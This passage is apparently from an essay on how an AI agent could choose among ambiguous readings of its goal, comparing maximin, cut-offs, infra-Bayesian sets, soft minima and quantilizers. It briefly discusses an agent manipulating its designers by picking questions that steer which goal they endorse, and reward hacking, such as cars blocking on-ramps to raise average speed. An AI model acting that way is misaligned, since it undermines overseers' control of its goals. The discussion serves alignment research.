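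*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact extent of the ambiguity for such agents, crediting the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. Behaviour in one environment cannot distinguish a reward r(s, a) from

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where Φ is any bounded function of the state, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a reward charges 9 for entering a room and pays 10 one step later. The two cancel, so this reward recommends the same behaviour as one that ignores the room. If the door later leads somewhere else, the charge remains without the payment, and the two rewards disagree. A change in the world can therefore separate rewards that no amount of earlier data could.

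The problem is worse if people discount the future as psychologists think they do, giving extra weight to the immediate present. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that such a person's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward to identify the right policy for it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead examines what an AI might do in new conditions, given that its past behaviour fits several world models.

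Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept the ambiguity and choose cautiously. They collect every reward that fits the feedback and minimise the largest loss over that set. They call this minimised loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback, and designers can use it to judge whether they need more feedback. For planning, the loss is regret. With R1, R2 and B in the set, the agent treats the sick and the uninformativeness is at most 1. Adding −R1 raises it to 3.5, even if the agent may toss a coin. The method assigns no credences to the rewards, so it cannot give −R1 less weight.

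Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a condition under which the ambiguity disappears. They assume that a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and that the agent knows which features the person believes are present. The agent can then recover the value of every outcome if the cases the person has judged together cover every mixture of features that can occur.

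Suppose the features are bodies and cells. When every living human cell was in a person, each case contained one body and roughly one body's worth of cells. Feedback then determined only the combined value of the two, which was enough because there were no other cases. A dish of HeLa cells has the second feature without the first, so the agent needs one honest judgement about a dish to settle whether cells have value in themselves. The result assumes the agent knows what the person believes and how the person turns beliefs into feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann said this kind of assumption was necessary, so the result doesn't contradict them.

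### Model splintering and natural refactorings

Armstrong has also worked on changes in the world model itself. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he defines model splintering as the breakdown of the concepts a goal is built on, and gives the disappearance of the ether from physics as an example.

His *model splintering formalism* describes a model by a set of features, a set of environments and the probabilities that connect them. A refinement is a new model that covers the old environments and predicts at least as well. It comes with a map q from new environments to the old ones they correspond to. A refactoring of the old reward R is a new reward R* that agrees with it wherever the map applies:

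R*(e) = R(q(e)).

De Blanc's method uses predictions to find the map, which then determines the goal. Armstrong's definition does not specify what R* should be in environments that have no old counterpart, where readings differ.

His main example is a factory that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. The cubes are also smooth and dark, while the eggs are furry and glow. An early model contains only colour, and the reward counts red objects. A later model adds texture, shape and glow. Counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects is now as good a refactoring as counting red ones, and so is any weighted sum of the four counts whose weights add up to 1. One such sum is cubes + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red. It gives every ordinary red cube a score of 1 but gives a furry, glowing red egg a score of −1.

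No harm follows while redness and smoothness go together. Once a furry red cube appears, counting red objects and counting smooth objects give different totals. A stranger refactoring counts every red object except one particular new cube. It fits the past perfectly but differs from the ordinary count of red objects once that cube arrives, even if the cube is an exact copy of the old ones. Under the bare definition, the arrival of any new object therefore splits the reward.

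The philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about prediction is an early version of the difficulty with the invariance theorem. He called something "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Which word is simpler depends on the language. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but in a language with basic words for "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", "green" needs the date in its definition.

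Rewards with exceptions can matter together even when each has negligible credence. Suppose there are a billion red cubes, naming one takes 30 bits, and stating that it is an exception takes five more. Each reward with an exception then has about one thirty-billionth of the plain reward's weight, but together they have about 3% of it. If the plain reward and these billion variants are the only candidates, a pessimistic agent with β at 0.99 would have to keep roughly 650 million of the variants.

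To exclude such cases, Armstrong requires a refactoring to be natural. He defines a natural refactoring as one with "some naturalness or simplicity properties", and says that a refinement splinters a reward if the reward has no unique natural refactoring. In a fuller version, he asks whether one can define the new reward "simply" from the new features. He concedes that these terms are vague and suggests that "simply" might mean algorithmic simplicity, which again depends on the language. *reward splintering as reverse of interpretability*, a short post, similarly calls for any departure from the simple goal to involve the least complexity, distortion or manipulation, but does not say how to measure them.

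A translation made in natural steps isn't always natural overall. If the agent in the factory first carried "count red objects" into a world where colour no longer predicts shape, and then added shape to its features, it would still be counting red objects. If it had compared the final model directly with the training examples, it would have found that the designers might equally have meant cubes. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the original examples.

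Selecting for naturalness can also exclude the correct reward. A commenter on his proposal pointed out that the factory's manager might keep one cube and one egg in a display case for visitors. The sorting machine should leave those two alone, so the correct reward is the one with the exceptions.

### Becoming cautious when natural refactorings disagree

Armstrong proposes that an agent should become conservative when its reward splinters, and very conservative when it splinters badly. He contrasts this with methods that have a fixed caution parameter, such as β in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, or q in the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction q of its possible acts instead of taking the best. He objects that β doesn't indicate when caution is appropriate, which is also true of q. He adds that both are hard to calibrate.

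This improves the timing of the agent's caution. While all living human cells were in people, an agent told to protect people could have acted confidently, because much the same acts were best under R1, R2 and B. Once HeLa cells arrived, the agent would have become cautious or asked its designers a question. But Armstrong compares the cautious step to taking the minimum over all the candidate rewards, as in inverse reward design. If B counts as natural, the agent then grows cell cultures, so the trigger does not make maximin itself safer.

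He also suggests a measure of how badly a reward has splintered:

Σ f(r) · m(r) − m(Σ f(r) · r).

Here f(r) is a weight that is larger for simple rewards that fit the examples, and m(r) is the highest score available on r. The measure is the smallest average regret of any act. With equal weights on R1, R2 and B, the measure is about 0.33, because treatment has a regret of one point on B. With the credences from the first programming language, it falls to 0.007, because the agent is almost certain of B and can satisfy it by growing cultures. A mistaken simplicity prior can therefore lead the agent to choose the wrong reading and also make the measure too low to trigger the warning.

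Armstrong imagines a powerful agent that asks its designers which reward to pursue and can predict which reward each possible question would lead them to endorse. By choosing the question, the agent would in effect choose its own goal. Armstrong suggests training the agent on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but he expects that a sufficiently capable agent could eventually predict and steer people's judgements about which questions are honest, too.

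### Whether some concepts are objectively natural

Defenders of simplicity can answer that one language is privileged for measuring description length. The philosopher David Lewis held that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, because sharing them makes things genuinely alike. The longer a property's definition in terms of these, the less natural it is. On this view, green is more natural than grue whatever words people use, and the privileged language is the one whose basic terms name the perfectly natural properties.

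Lewis also used naturalness to explain meaning. On his account, a word means whatever best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word, so naturalness can decide between meanings that fit equally well. Applying this to the agent would exclude readings with arbitrary exceptions. It might also favour B over R2, since a definition of a cell in terms of physics is probably much shorter than a definition of a mind. To rescue the right reading, a defender would have to show that some properties are natural in Lewis's sense and that what the designers value is one of them.

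The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with John Wentworth, is more promising because it isn't tied to basic physics. It holds that different learners studying the same world tend to form the same high-level concepts, because little of the detail about any object affects things far away. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on translating between two agents' hidden variables supports a version of this for variables that meet its conditions. If "person" is such a concept, an agent that comes to model the world as cells should still form it, and the designers would only have to point to it.

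But "cell" also looks like a natural abstraction, since biologists everywhere use it and it predicts a great deal. The hypothesis could therefore reduce a vast number of readings to a short list that still includes B. Its defenders would have to show that independent learners form the concept the designers intended and apply it the same way in unusual cases, such as a living body whose mind has permanently ceased. These cases separate R1 from R2, but they are rare in the data from which the learners form their concepts.

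## Is excluding readings the same as choosing one?

Removing B from the candidate set makes the agent treat the sick, but somebody has to decide that B should go. The designers turned to maximin to avoid decisions of that kind. The objection has four premises:

1. The designers adopted maximin because they could not select one reading.
2. Unless they exclude some readings, an absurd one can control the agent's choice.
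3. To exclude readings, they need a standard for which ones are acceptable.
4. That standard is what they lacked in the first place.

If all four are true, maximin over readings is of little use. Designers need the standard to use maximin safely, and once they have it, they can select a reading without maximin.

Premise 1 is true of only some designers. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for concentrating on bad cases. Ambiguity aversion means deciding pessimistically because you can't give the possibilities sharp probabilities. Risk avoidance means paying more attention to the worse possibilities even if you can give them sharp probabilities. A risk-avoiding designer might have credences of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04 in R1, R2 and B, and could exclude B without learning anything new. But that designer has less reason to use maximin, which ignores the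 credences.

Premise 2 is true as stated, though an absurd reading often makes no difference to the choice. Premise 3 doesn't cover every repair, since some rules reduce a reading's influence without excluding it. But if the designers exclude readings, they need a standard for deciding which ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that behaviour and simplicity alone won't provide it.

Premise 4 is the weakest. To exclude a reading, you only have to know that it is wrong, and you can know that without knowing which reading is right.

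### Soares's charge that maximin's caution is arbitrary

A sceptic could reply that maximin involves an arbitrary choice even before anyone excludes a reading. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues this in *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay against maximin expected utility. The rule averages over ordinary odds but takes a minimum over Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty to which people can't attach probabilities.

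In Soares's Game of Drawers, you face one of two boxes but don't know which. You must open either the risky drawer or the safe one.

| | Risky drawer | Safe drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (average $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (average $5) | gain $10 |
| Lower average | $3 | $2 |

The rule picks the risky drawer, which loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred, although the safe drawer never pays less than $2. Box 1 controls the choice. Someone who considered the boxes equally likely and averaged over them would value the safe drawer at $6 and the risky one at $4, so they would open the safe drawer. They would switch to the risky drawer only if Box 1 had a probability above 5/6.

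The same thing can happen to an agent that takes the minimum over readings and averages over facts. Suppose a standard drug is certain to score 8 on both R1 and R2, while an experimental drug has a 1% chance of scoring 900 on both and otherwise scores 0. The experimental drug averages 9 on each reading, so the agent uses it, even though it has a 99% chance of helping nobody. Taking the minimum over facts as well would not solve this. As Soares's essay points out, there is always some chance that your whole picture of the world is wrong, so the designers would need a cut-off for facts too.

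Soares would put the caution into the utilities instead. He prefers a sure $100 to a bet that pays $101 unless a thousand-sided die lands on 1, in which case he pays $898. The bet is worth slightly more on average, but a large loss hurts more than a few extra dollars help. If the same numbers measured utility, he would take the bet, because they would already account for how much the loss hurts. His argument is close to Armstrong's case for averaging and has a similar gap. It assumes that we have a utility function to adjust, but the agent told to protect people doesn't know which utility function is right.

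The distinction between uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about readings need not be arbitrary. An agent can learn how often a drug works by watching patients, but it can't learn which reading of its goal is right that way. This is a reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, but not in itself a reason to take the minimum across readings.

Soares accepts that you should play defensively against a real adversary. A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of someone who flips a coin, looks at it and offers you a bet. You would be unwise to take either side, even if you think heads and tails are equally likely. But nobody picks a reading of the goal to spite the agent. The designers wrote the goal hoping the agent would understand it.

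He also concedes that the rule can be a good heuristic for people, who are overconfident and rarely know their own utilities. This concession matters because it applies to designers too. The Game of Drawers is a good argument against adopting maximin to avoid bad outcomes in general. It is a weaker argument against a designer who only wants to guard against misreading the goal, but that designer still has to decide what to do about B.

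### Ruling out an error and finding the answer

Designers can exclude one reading without choosing among the others, just as someone who can't tell whether a smudged word is "form" or "from" can still be sure it isn't "elephant". They can rule out B by asking one question about a dish of HeLa cells, which almost everybody would answer the same way. To choose between R1 and R2, they would have to decide how much it matters that a body is alive after its mind has permanently ceased, and people disagree about that.

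The designers don't need a precise credence in B, because expected value in the original two-act table favours treatment at any credence in B below 5/6. Committee members could disagree completely about bodies and minds, with credences in B anywhere from one in a billion to one in two, and still agree to drop B for this choice.

The saving looks smaller when measured in bits. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely readings takes ten bits, and cutting the list to two takes nine. The first nine bits may be much easier to get than the tenth, but only if the designers can recognise bad readings in bulk. They can't examine a billion readings one at a time, and a general rule for excluding bad ones has the same problems with thresholds and programming languages as before.

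The designers can make two mistakes, dropping the right reading or keeping a wrong one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares a virus scanner that flags a harmless program with a scanner that misses a malicious program. It reports that scientists ordinarily guard mainly against false alarms, while several writers think regulators should prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. Keeping a doubtful reading isn't always safer than dropping it, though it looks like the choice those writers recommend to regulators.

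We can see this by adding an act that keeps as many bodies as possible on life support, with no regard for minds. It scores 12 on R1, 0 on R2 and 1 on B. If only R1 and R2 are in doubt, an agent that keeps both readings treats the sick, while an agent that drops R2 uses life support. The table shows the points lost on whichever reading turns out to be right.

| Reading in doubt | Acts compared | Loss from keeping it if it is wrong | Loss from dropping it if it is right |
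|---|---|---|---|
| R2: minds | treatment, life support | 2 | 8 |
| B: cells | treatment, cultures | 7 if R1 is right, 5 if R2 is | 1 |

"When in doubt, keep it" is therefore good advice about R2 but bad advice about B. The figures depend on B's unit, though. If the cultures scored 1,000 on B and B were right, dropping it would lose 999 points. The designers could then be confident that treatment had the higher expected value only if their credence in B was below about half a per cent.

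### Varying the cut-off

Designers can test how much a cut-off matters by moving it and checking whether the agent's act changes. Suppose the agent has the earlier credences of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, and keeps the most plausible readings until their total credence exceeds β. When the options are life support, treatment and cultures, the results are as follows.

| β | Readings kept | Worst score: life support | Worst score: treatment | Worst score: cultures | Act chosen |
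|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | R1 | 12 | 10 | 3 | life support |
| 0.60 to just under 0.96 | R1, R2 | 0 | 8 | 3 | treatment |
| 0.96 or more | R1, R2, B | 0 | 1 | 2 | cultures |

Here the choice of reading depends on the cut-off, β. If the designers move β from 0.95 to 0.97, the agent stops treating the sick and grows cell cultures instead, though nothing it has observed supports one value over the other. Arguing about where to set β amounts to arguing about whether R2 and B belong in the set, so the designers may as well discuss that openly.

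But excluding B still leaves open whether R1 or R2 is right. In the middle band, the agent is unsure whether the designers meant bodies or minds, and it rejects life support because they may have meant minds. That is the protection the designers wanted from maximin, and to get it they only had to make a judgement about B.

In other cases, the cut-off makes no difference. Suppose the agent can vaccinate children instead of treating the sick, and the scores are these:

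| Act | R1: bodies | R2: minds | B: cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate children | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Use life support | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Grow cell cultures | 3 | 3 | 6 |

On R1 alone, vaccination beats the next best option by 9 to 8. With R1 and R2 in the set, vaccination's worst score is 9 and the next best option's is 3. Adding B lowers vaccination's worst score to 4, but the next best is still 3. So the agent vaccinates at every value of β, although the cultures score higher on B. It vaccinates for any candidate set that includes R1 or R2, so the designers could badly misjudge the order of plausibility without changing what the agent does.

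The designers should vary the units too. If they shrink B's scores to less than three-quarters of their present size, the full set favours the cultures. If the cultures scored only 2 on B, vaccination would be best on every reading, and no change of unit or zero point could alter that. Economists have a "unanimity rule" that ranks one act above another only when it is better according to every member of the set. Hill observes in a survey that few people dispute the rule's rankings, and that the difficulty is what to do when it gives none.

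### Reliability, realism and stakes

Decision theorists and philosophers tried to justify cut-offs for maximin before anyone needed one for an AI's goal. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a cut-off in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982). In their example, Miss Julie is deciding whether to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and thinks they are evenly matched. She knows nothing about either player in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better but not which one. She might put each player's chance of winning at a half in all three matches, but she has good grounds for relying on that number only in the first.

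Gärdenfors and Sahlin therefore give each probability distribution compatible with the agent's knowledge a score for epistemic reliability, which reflects how much information supports it. She drops the distributions that score below a chosen level and applies maximin expected utility to the rest. The more risk she is willing to take, the higher she may set that level and the more distributions she may ignore.

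The cut-off is thus openly a matter of taste, and it won't always remove the difficulty. Soares considers a one-sided match that is already over, so the right credence that a given player won is either 0 or 1. If both credences stay in the set, someone using maximin expected utility must refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one, because the bet is certain to lose under one of them.

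The method was designed for facts, but it could also apply to readings if the designers' answers and the ordinary use of the word "people" count as information. Suppose R1, R2 and B then had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Any level between 0.1 and 0.8 would exclude B and keep the others, so the designers wouldn't have to agree on an exact level. The gap would come from what the designers know about language and their own intentions.

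The precautionary principle is the idea that society should act against serious threats before the science is certain. Unrestricted maximin would make a poor version of it because it ignores how unlikely a threat is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) restricts maximin to cases that meet Rawls's conditions and adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic, so that only credible threats count.

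This wording does not specify how credible a threat has to be. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, also notices a tension. One of Gardiner's conditions is that decision makers lack probabilities or have reason to distrust them, but without any probabilities they could hardly tell which threats are realistic. Hopster concludes that the probabilities must be unclear rather than absent, as when scientists can say only that the chance that an ice sheet has become unstable is between 1% and 18%.

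Hopster holds that a threat must be credible before its size matters. This rule excludes fears that 5G phone networks damage health, however terrible the damage would be. Some critics object that such a rule makes decisions depend too much on where the boundary is drawn. Hopster replies that the boundary may be vague, but there are clear cases on either side of it. This reply is fair if no case near the boundary controls the choice, which can be tested by moving the boundary and seeing whether the choice changes.

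Gardiner's condition doesn't carry over directly to goals, because it screens outcomes by whether they could happen. Treating the sick would leave fewer living cells than growing cultures, so B gives treatment a low score because of a realistic outcome. It is unrealistic to think the designers would mind that outcome, so they would have to screen interpretations of their words instead.

The encyclopedia lists David Resnik's criteria for a plausible threat, which give mixed results if the designers use them to exclude readings. Coherence with everything else the designers have said counts against B, but precision and simplicity may well count in its favour. *There is no core to precaution* casts doubt on whether any single rule can capture precaution, and instead describes various practices from navigation.

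Daniel Steel has a more definite way of setting the standard of evidence. According to the encyclopedia, he first chooses a safety target, then lowers the evidence needed for action as far as he can without making the principle forbid the remedy it recommends. For readings, this could mean admitting as many as possible while some act still meets the target on all of them. If the target is a score of 5, treatment meets it on R1 and R2, but no act meets it on all three readings once B is included, so the designers leave B out. If the target is 2, the cultures meet it on all three readings and B stays. The designers choose a target instead of a cut-off, which they may find easier to discuss. But this method excludes readings because they are hard to satisfy, and a demanding reading could be the right one.

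In *Confidence and decision*, Brian Hill (2013) sets the cut-off by how much is at stake. He imagines a governor who approves a factory because experts think there is at most a one in 100,000 chance of its fumes reaching nearby crops. The governor then considers a plan to grow genetically modified maize on the same site. The chance of pollen reaching other farms is the same, but the benefits and possible harm are a thousand times larger, and the governor no longer trusts the estimate enough to rely on it.

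Hill restates the case as two bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn of a million balls. At least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. Advisers who haven't counted the balls estimate that at most ten are red. The small bet wins $10,000 if the ball is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. The large bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand.

| Bet | Average value with 10 red balls | Average value with 10,000 red balls |
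|---|---|---|
| Small | $9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Large | $9,989,900 | −$100,000 |

Maximin expected utility uses the same set of probabilities for both bets, so a governor who follows it has to accept both or reject both. Hill's rule allows him to rely on his advisers for the small bet and on the full range for the large one. The sets of probabilities are nested, and a larger set corresponds to greater confidence, because fewer judgements hold under every probability in it. A function that Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient assigns a set to each level of stakes. Hill measures an act's stakes by its worst possible consequence.

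The cut-off therefore depends on the stakes and on the decision maker's willingness to act without much confidence. Hill argues in a survey that this separates beliefs, which the nested sets represent, from attitudes to uncertainty, which the function represents. Experts could then supply the beliefs while the public supplies the attitudes. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) defends the approach as a general guide to choice under severe uncertainty.

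Applying this approach directly to readings would do harm. The nested sets would be R1 alone, then R1 and R2, then R1, R2 and B. The agent would use life support when little was at stake, treat the sick when more was, and grow cell cultures when the most was. Raising the stakes a thousandfold on every reading doesn't change which act is best for a given set, but it can add B to the set. The agent would then follow B in the decisions that matter most to patients.

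The designers would also have to specify which readings count in judging the stakes. If B counts, subtracting 100 from all of its scores makes every act look grave, which could bring B into the set even though B still ranks the acts in the same order.

Hill's separate version for goals, *Confidence in preferences* (2012), requires more confidence in a preference as the decision becomes more important. If the decision maker has too little confidence in the relevant preferences for a decision of that importance, the theory recommends deferring it instead of choosing by the worst case. An agent following Hill's account would refer an important choice between treatment and cultures to its designers. The designers would still have to make the judgement about B, and patients might have to wait, but the designers could make it for that particular decision without first fixing a cut-off for every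 other one.

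## Theoretical proposals that limit a reading's influence without a cut-off

An agent can defer to its designers only if they are available to answer. Several proposals instead let the agent choose and keep B among its hypotheses, but limit how much B can affect the result. None of them requires a threshold, though each requires the designers to make some other judgement.

### Taking the worst case inside each hypothesis

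Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision that the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. Kosoy explained in an interview with AXRP (2021) that it deals with "non-realizability", where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. This is always the case when the world is too complicated for the agent to model exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore describes only part of the world. For example, it might give probabilities for the even-numbered digits of a sequence and leave the odd-numbered ones open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in what the hypothesis leaves open.

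Within a set, the agent applies maximin expected utility, as if an adversary had picked the distribution, as Kosoy put it in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Across sets it uses an ordinary prior. If the hypotheses H₁, H₂, … have weights w₁, w₂, …, an act's score is

G(a) = Σ wᵢ · min E_P[U(a)], with each minimum taken over the distributions P in Hᵢ.

Kosoy says that such an agent assumes the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable. For example, one of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly.

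A commenter tested this with a gambler at a row of slot machines, in a building that a meteor might hit. If the agent gives 95% to the ordinary game and 5% to a hypothesis on which anything could happen, the worst case under the second hypothesis is death, whichever machine the agent plays. This lowers every act's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. A meteor that brought bliss to everyone wouldn't affect it either. The commenter objected that some acts, such as tearful goodbyes, keep their value under a meteor. The reply was that an agent with both possibilities in a single set would indeed spend a lot of time on goodbyes, but an agent with only 5% on the meteor hypothesis would take only small precautions, like calling its parents.

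All this concerns uncertainty about environments. The forum post *is infra bayesianism applicable to value learning* asks whether the theory can handle an uncertain goal, since calculating its minimum requires a utility function and a value learner doesn't yet have one. Designers could still use the formula by putting readings of the goal into the sets in place of environments, but the result would then depend heavily on how they grouped the readings.

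| Sets and weights | Treat the sick | Grow cell cultures | Convert everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 and B together (1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R1 (0.4995), R2 (0.4995), B (0.001) | 8.99 | 3.00 | 1,000 |
| R1 and R2 together (0.999), B (0.001) | 7.99 | 3.00 | 1,000 |
| R1 and R2 together (0.999), all three together (0.001) | 7.99 | 3.00 | 0 |

The top row is plain maximin and the second is expected value. Putting B in its own set brings back fanaticism. The last grouping avoids both failures, and its weights can be very rough, because the agent treats the sick as long as the set containing B has a weight below 5/6. The designers also don't have to divide their credence between bodies and minds. If they gave R1 a credence of 0.9 and R2 almost all the rest, an expected-value agent would prefer mindless life support to treatment by 10.8 to 9.8, but life support scores 0 under the last grouping.

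Reading "people" as those who have since died produced a tie under maximin, but now it has the same effect as the meteor. Adding this reading to the largest set makes all three acts score 0 on that set, so the set drops out, and B drops out with it.

This grouping has two weaknesses. The result still depends on B's unit, because if treatment scored −10,000 on B, a weight of 0.001 would be enough for B to control the choice. And an agent that can randomise would add a seven-in-a-million chance of converting everything, the same as under plain maximin.

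Kosoy's learning guarantee doesn't carry over either. In the long run, the agent gets at least the utility guaranteed under any hypothesis that the true environment satisfies. But the agent has to discover which hypothesis that is, and R1, R2 and B predict the same observations. Kosoy has also found that rules which add the worst case for one reward to the worst case for another are not learnable in general. There may be no policy that, given enough patience, does nearly as well under every hypothesis as if the agent had known the right one from the start. An agent would be using such a rule if it worked out separate worst environments for bodies and for cells, then added the results. Averaging the rewards first and taking one worst case avoids this problem, but the agent then handles uncertainty about goals by expected value.

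### Adding logarithms

The essay *The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. A helpful answer has to address what the altruist cares about, which "soul" describes badly. One commenter asked whether an AI could apply maximin to every possible reinterpretation of its target. Another suggested adding up logarithms instead:

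L(a) = log V(r₁, a) + log V(r₂, a) + … + log V(rₙ, a).

Going from 1 to 2 then counts as much as going from 10 to 20, so low scores matter most, but higher scores still count. The commenter's reason was that the AI would keep making improvements that help one target and harm none, whereas under maximin such improvements often don't count.

Ranking acts by the sum of the logarithms of their scores gives the same order as ranking them by the product of their scores. Treatment's product is 10 × 8 × 1 = 80 and the cultures' is 18, so the agent treats the sick. B's unit no longer affects the choice, because multiplying B's scores by ten multiplies both products by ten. B's zero point still does. Subtracting 0.9 from both of B's scores lowers treatment's product to 8 and the cultures' to 9.9, so the agent chooses the cultures.

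The formula does not include credence, so its result depends on how many readings the designers list. If they list B as four slight variants, growing cultures scores higher, by 144 to 80. Weighting each logarithm by the credence in its reading prevents this. With the remaining credence split equally between R1 and R2, the agent then grows cultures only if its credence in B is above about 61%.

A score of 0 on any reading rules a treatment out, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. This excludes converting everything, which scores 0 on R1 and R2, but it would also exclude a treatment that scored 0 on B, at any credence in B above zero. The protection is weaker when the agent can choose lotteries. If it takes logarithms of expected scores, the unweighted rule favours a one-in-three chance of converting everything, and the weighted rule favours a chance roughly equal to the credence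 in B. Taking the logarithm of each result before averaging over chance would prevent this, but the rule would then forbid nearly every real act, because almost any act has some chance of a result worth nothing on some reading.

The commenter who proposed the rule doubted that it would be practical, because any uncertainty about the target would produce too many possibilities for the AI to track an act's score on all of them. Someone replied that ordinary planning also involves exponentially many plans, and capable agents manage. That is a fair point about computation, but planners manage by ignoring most plans, and an agent that ignores most readings needs some way to tell which ones to consider.

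### Softening the minimum

A soft minimum lets designers choose a point between the average and the minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one for training language models on human feedback, where several learned reward models may score the same response differently. In the notation used here, with τ for the scale, it is

S(a) = −τ log Σ c(r) · e^(−V(r, a)/τ).

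The derivation uses an imagined adversary who can replace the agent's credences with worse ones, subject to a penalty of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The adversary does best to multiply each credence by e^(−V/τ) and rescale, so the adversary's weights depend on the agent's credences, unlike the least favourable weights for maximin. S is close to the average when τ is very large, because the penalty deters almost any change, and close to the lowest score when τ is near zero, because the penalty is negligible.

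| Scale τ | Credence in B 0.001: treatment, cultures | Act chosen | Credence in B one in a billion: treatment, cultures | Act chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.94, 3.00 | treat | 8.95, 3.00 | treat |
| 1 | 7.49, 3.00 | treat | 8.57, 3.00 | treat |
| 0.1 | 1.69, 2.69 | cultures | 3.07, 3.00 | treat |
| 0.01 | 1.07, 2.07 | cultures | 1.21, 2.21 | cultures |

A reading's credence matters again, but weakly. For any reading r, the formula caps the score of an act a at V(r, a) + τ log(1/c(r)). Each tenfold cut in the reading's credence raises this cap by only 2.3τ. Making B a million times less plausible therefore lets the designers reduce τ by a factor of only about three before B controls the agent's choice.

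The same ceiling protects against fanaticism. At a credence of 0.001 in B, converting everything scores at most about a thousandth of τ, because R1 and R2 give it 0. Conversion overtakes treatment only if τ is above about 9,000, while B makes the agent grow cultures only if τ is below about 0.29. Between those values the agent treats the sick, so the designers have a lot of room for error. If the agent can randomise, it still adds a small chance of conversion, about twelve in a million when τ is 1. But this range depends on B's zero point. Subtracting 10 from both of B's scores makes the agent grow cultures at τ = 1.

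Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ by default to the coefficient that training on human feedback already uses to penalize moving away from the original model. They do this for simplicity and say that the two values need not be equal. Designers can't work out how seriously to take B from a penalty on moving away from the original model.

Designers may also miss B when they approximate the formula. A common shortcut subtracts the variance of the scores, divided by 2τ, from their average. For treatment, nearly all of that variance comes from the disagreement between R1 and R2, and at τ = 0.05 the shortcut gives −1.64, which is lower than the score under any reading. Another shortcut uses a sample of three to ten reward models. If the agent drew ten readings at random, in proportion to its credence in each, it would miss B 99% of the time. Sampling addresses the worry about tracking too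 many readings, but it does so by imposing a cut-off that depends on chance.

### Trusting a reading only about familiar behaviour

The remaining proposals compare a reading with behaviour that the designers already trust. The oldest is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which chooses from the top fraction q of acts, weighting each act by how often a trusted base policy would choose it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the guarantee that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base policy, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This holds because a quantilizer never makes any act more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does.

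Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates this as a worst-case problem. The true reward is the stated reward U plus an unstated part, which could be any function that averages at least −k under the base policy. If the unstated part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected U minus k/q, and with a suitable q, no other strategy has a better guarantee.

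Suppose the designers gave the agent B as its goal. The base policy imitates a hospital's doctors, who treat the sick on 49% of occasions, grow cultures on 1% and do nothing on the other 50%. Doing nothing scores 0 on every reading. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 grows cultures 10% of the time and treats the sick the other 90%. With q = 0.01 it always grows cultures. It never converts everything, whatever q is, because the doctors never do. So B's influence depends on how often doctors already take the actions B scores highly, not on any credence in B.

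*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

Carey also found that if the unstated part can be positive without bound, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee, because a huge gain on one ordinary act could offset a huge loss on another in the average. In small experiments on three games, agents that maximised the stated reward exploited it every time. Quantilizers did better than those agents, but clearly beat imitation only in the hopping-robot game. They did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied.

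*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a stated reward, or proxy, as reasonable if it has a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes under normal driving, but self-driving cars that maximised it blocked a motorway's on-ramps to keep the main road clear. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

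To prevent it, the agent maximises

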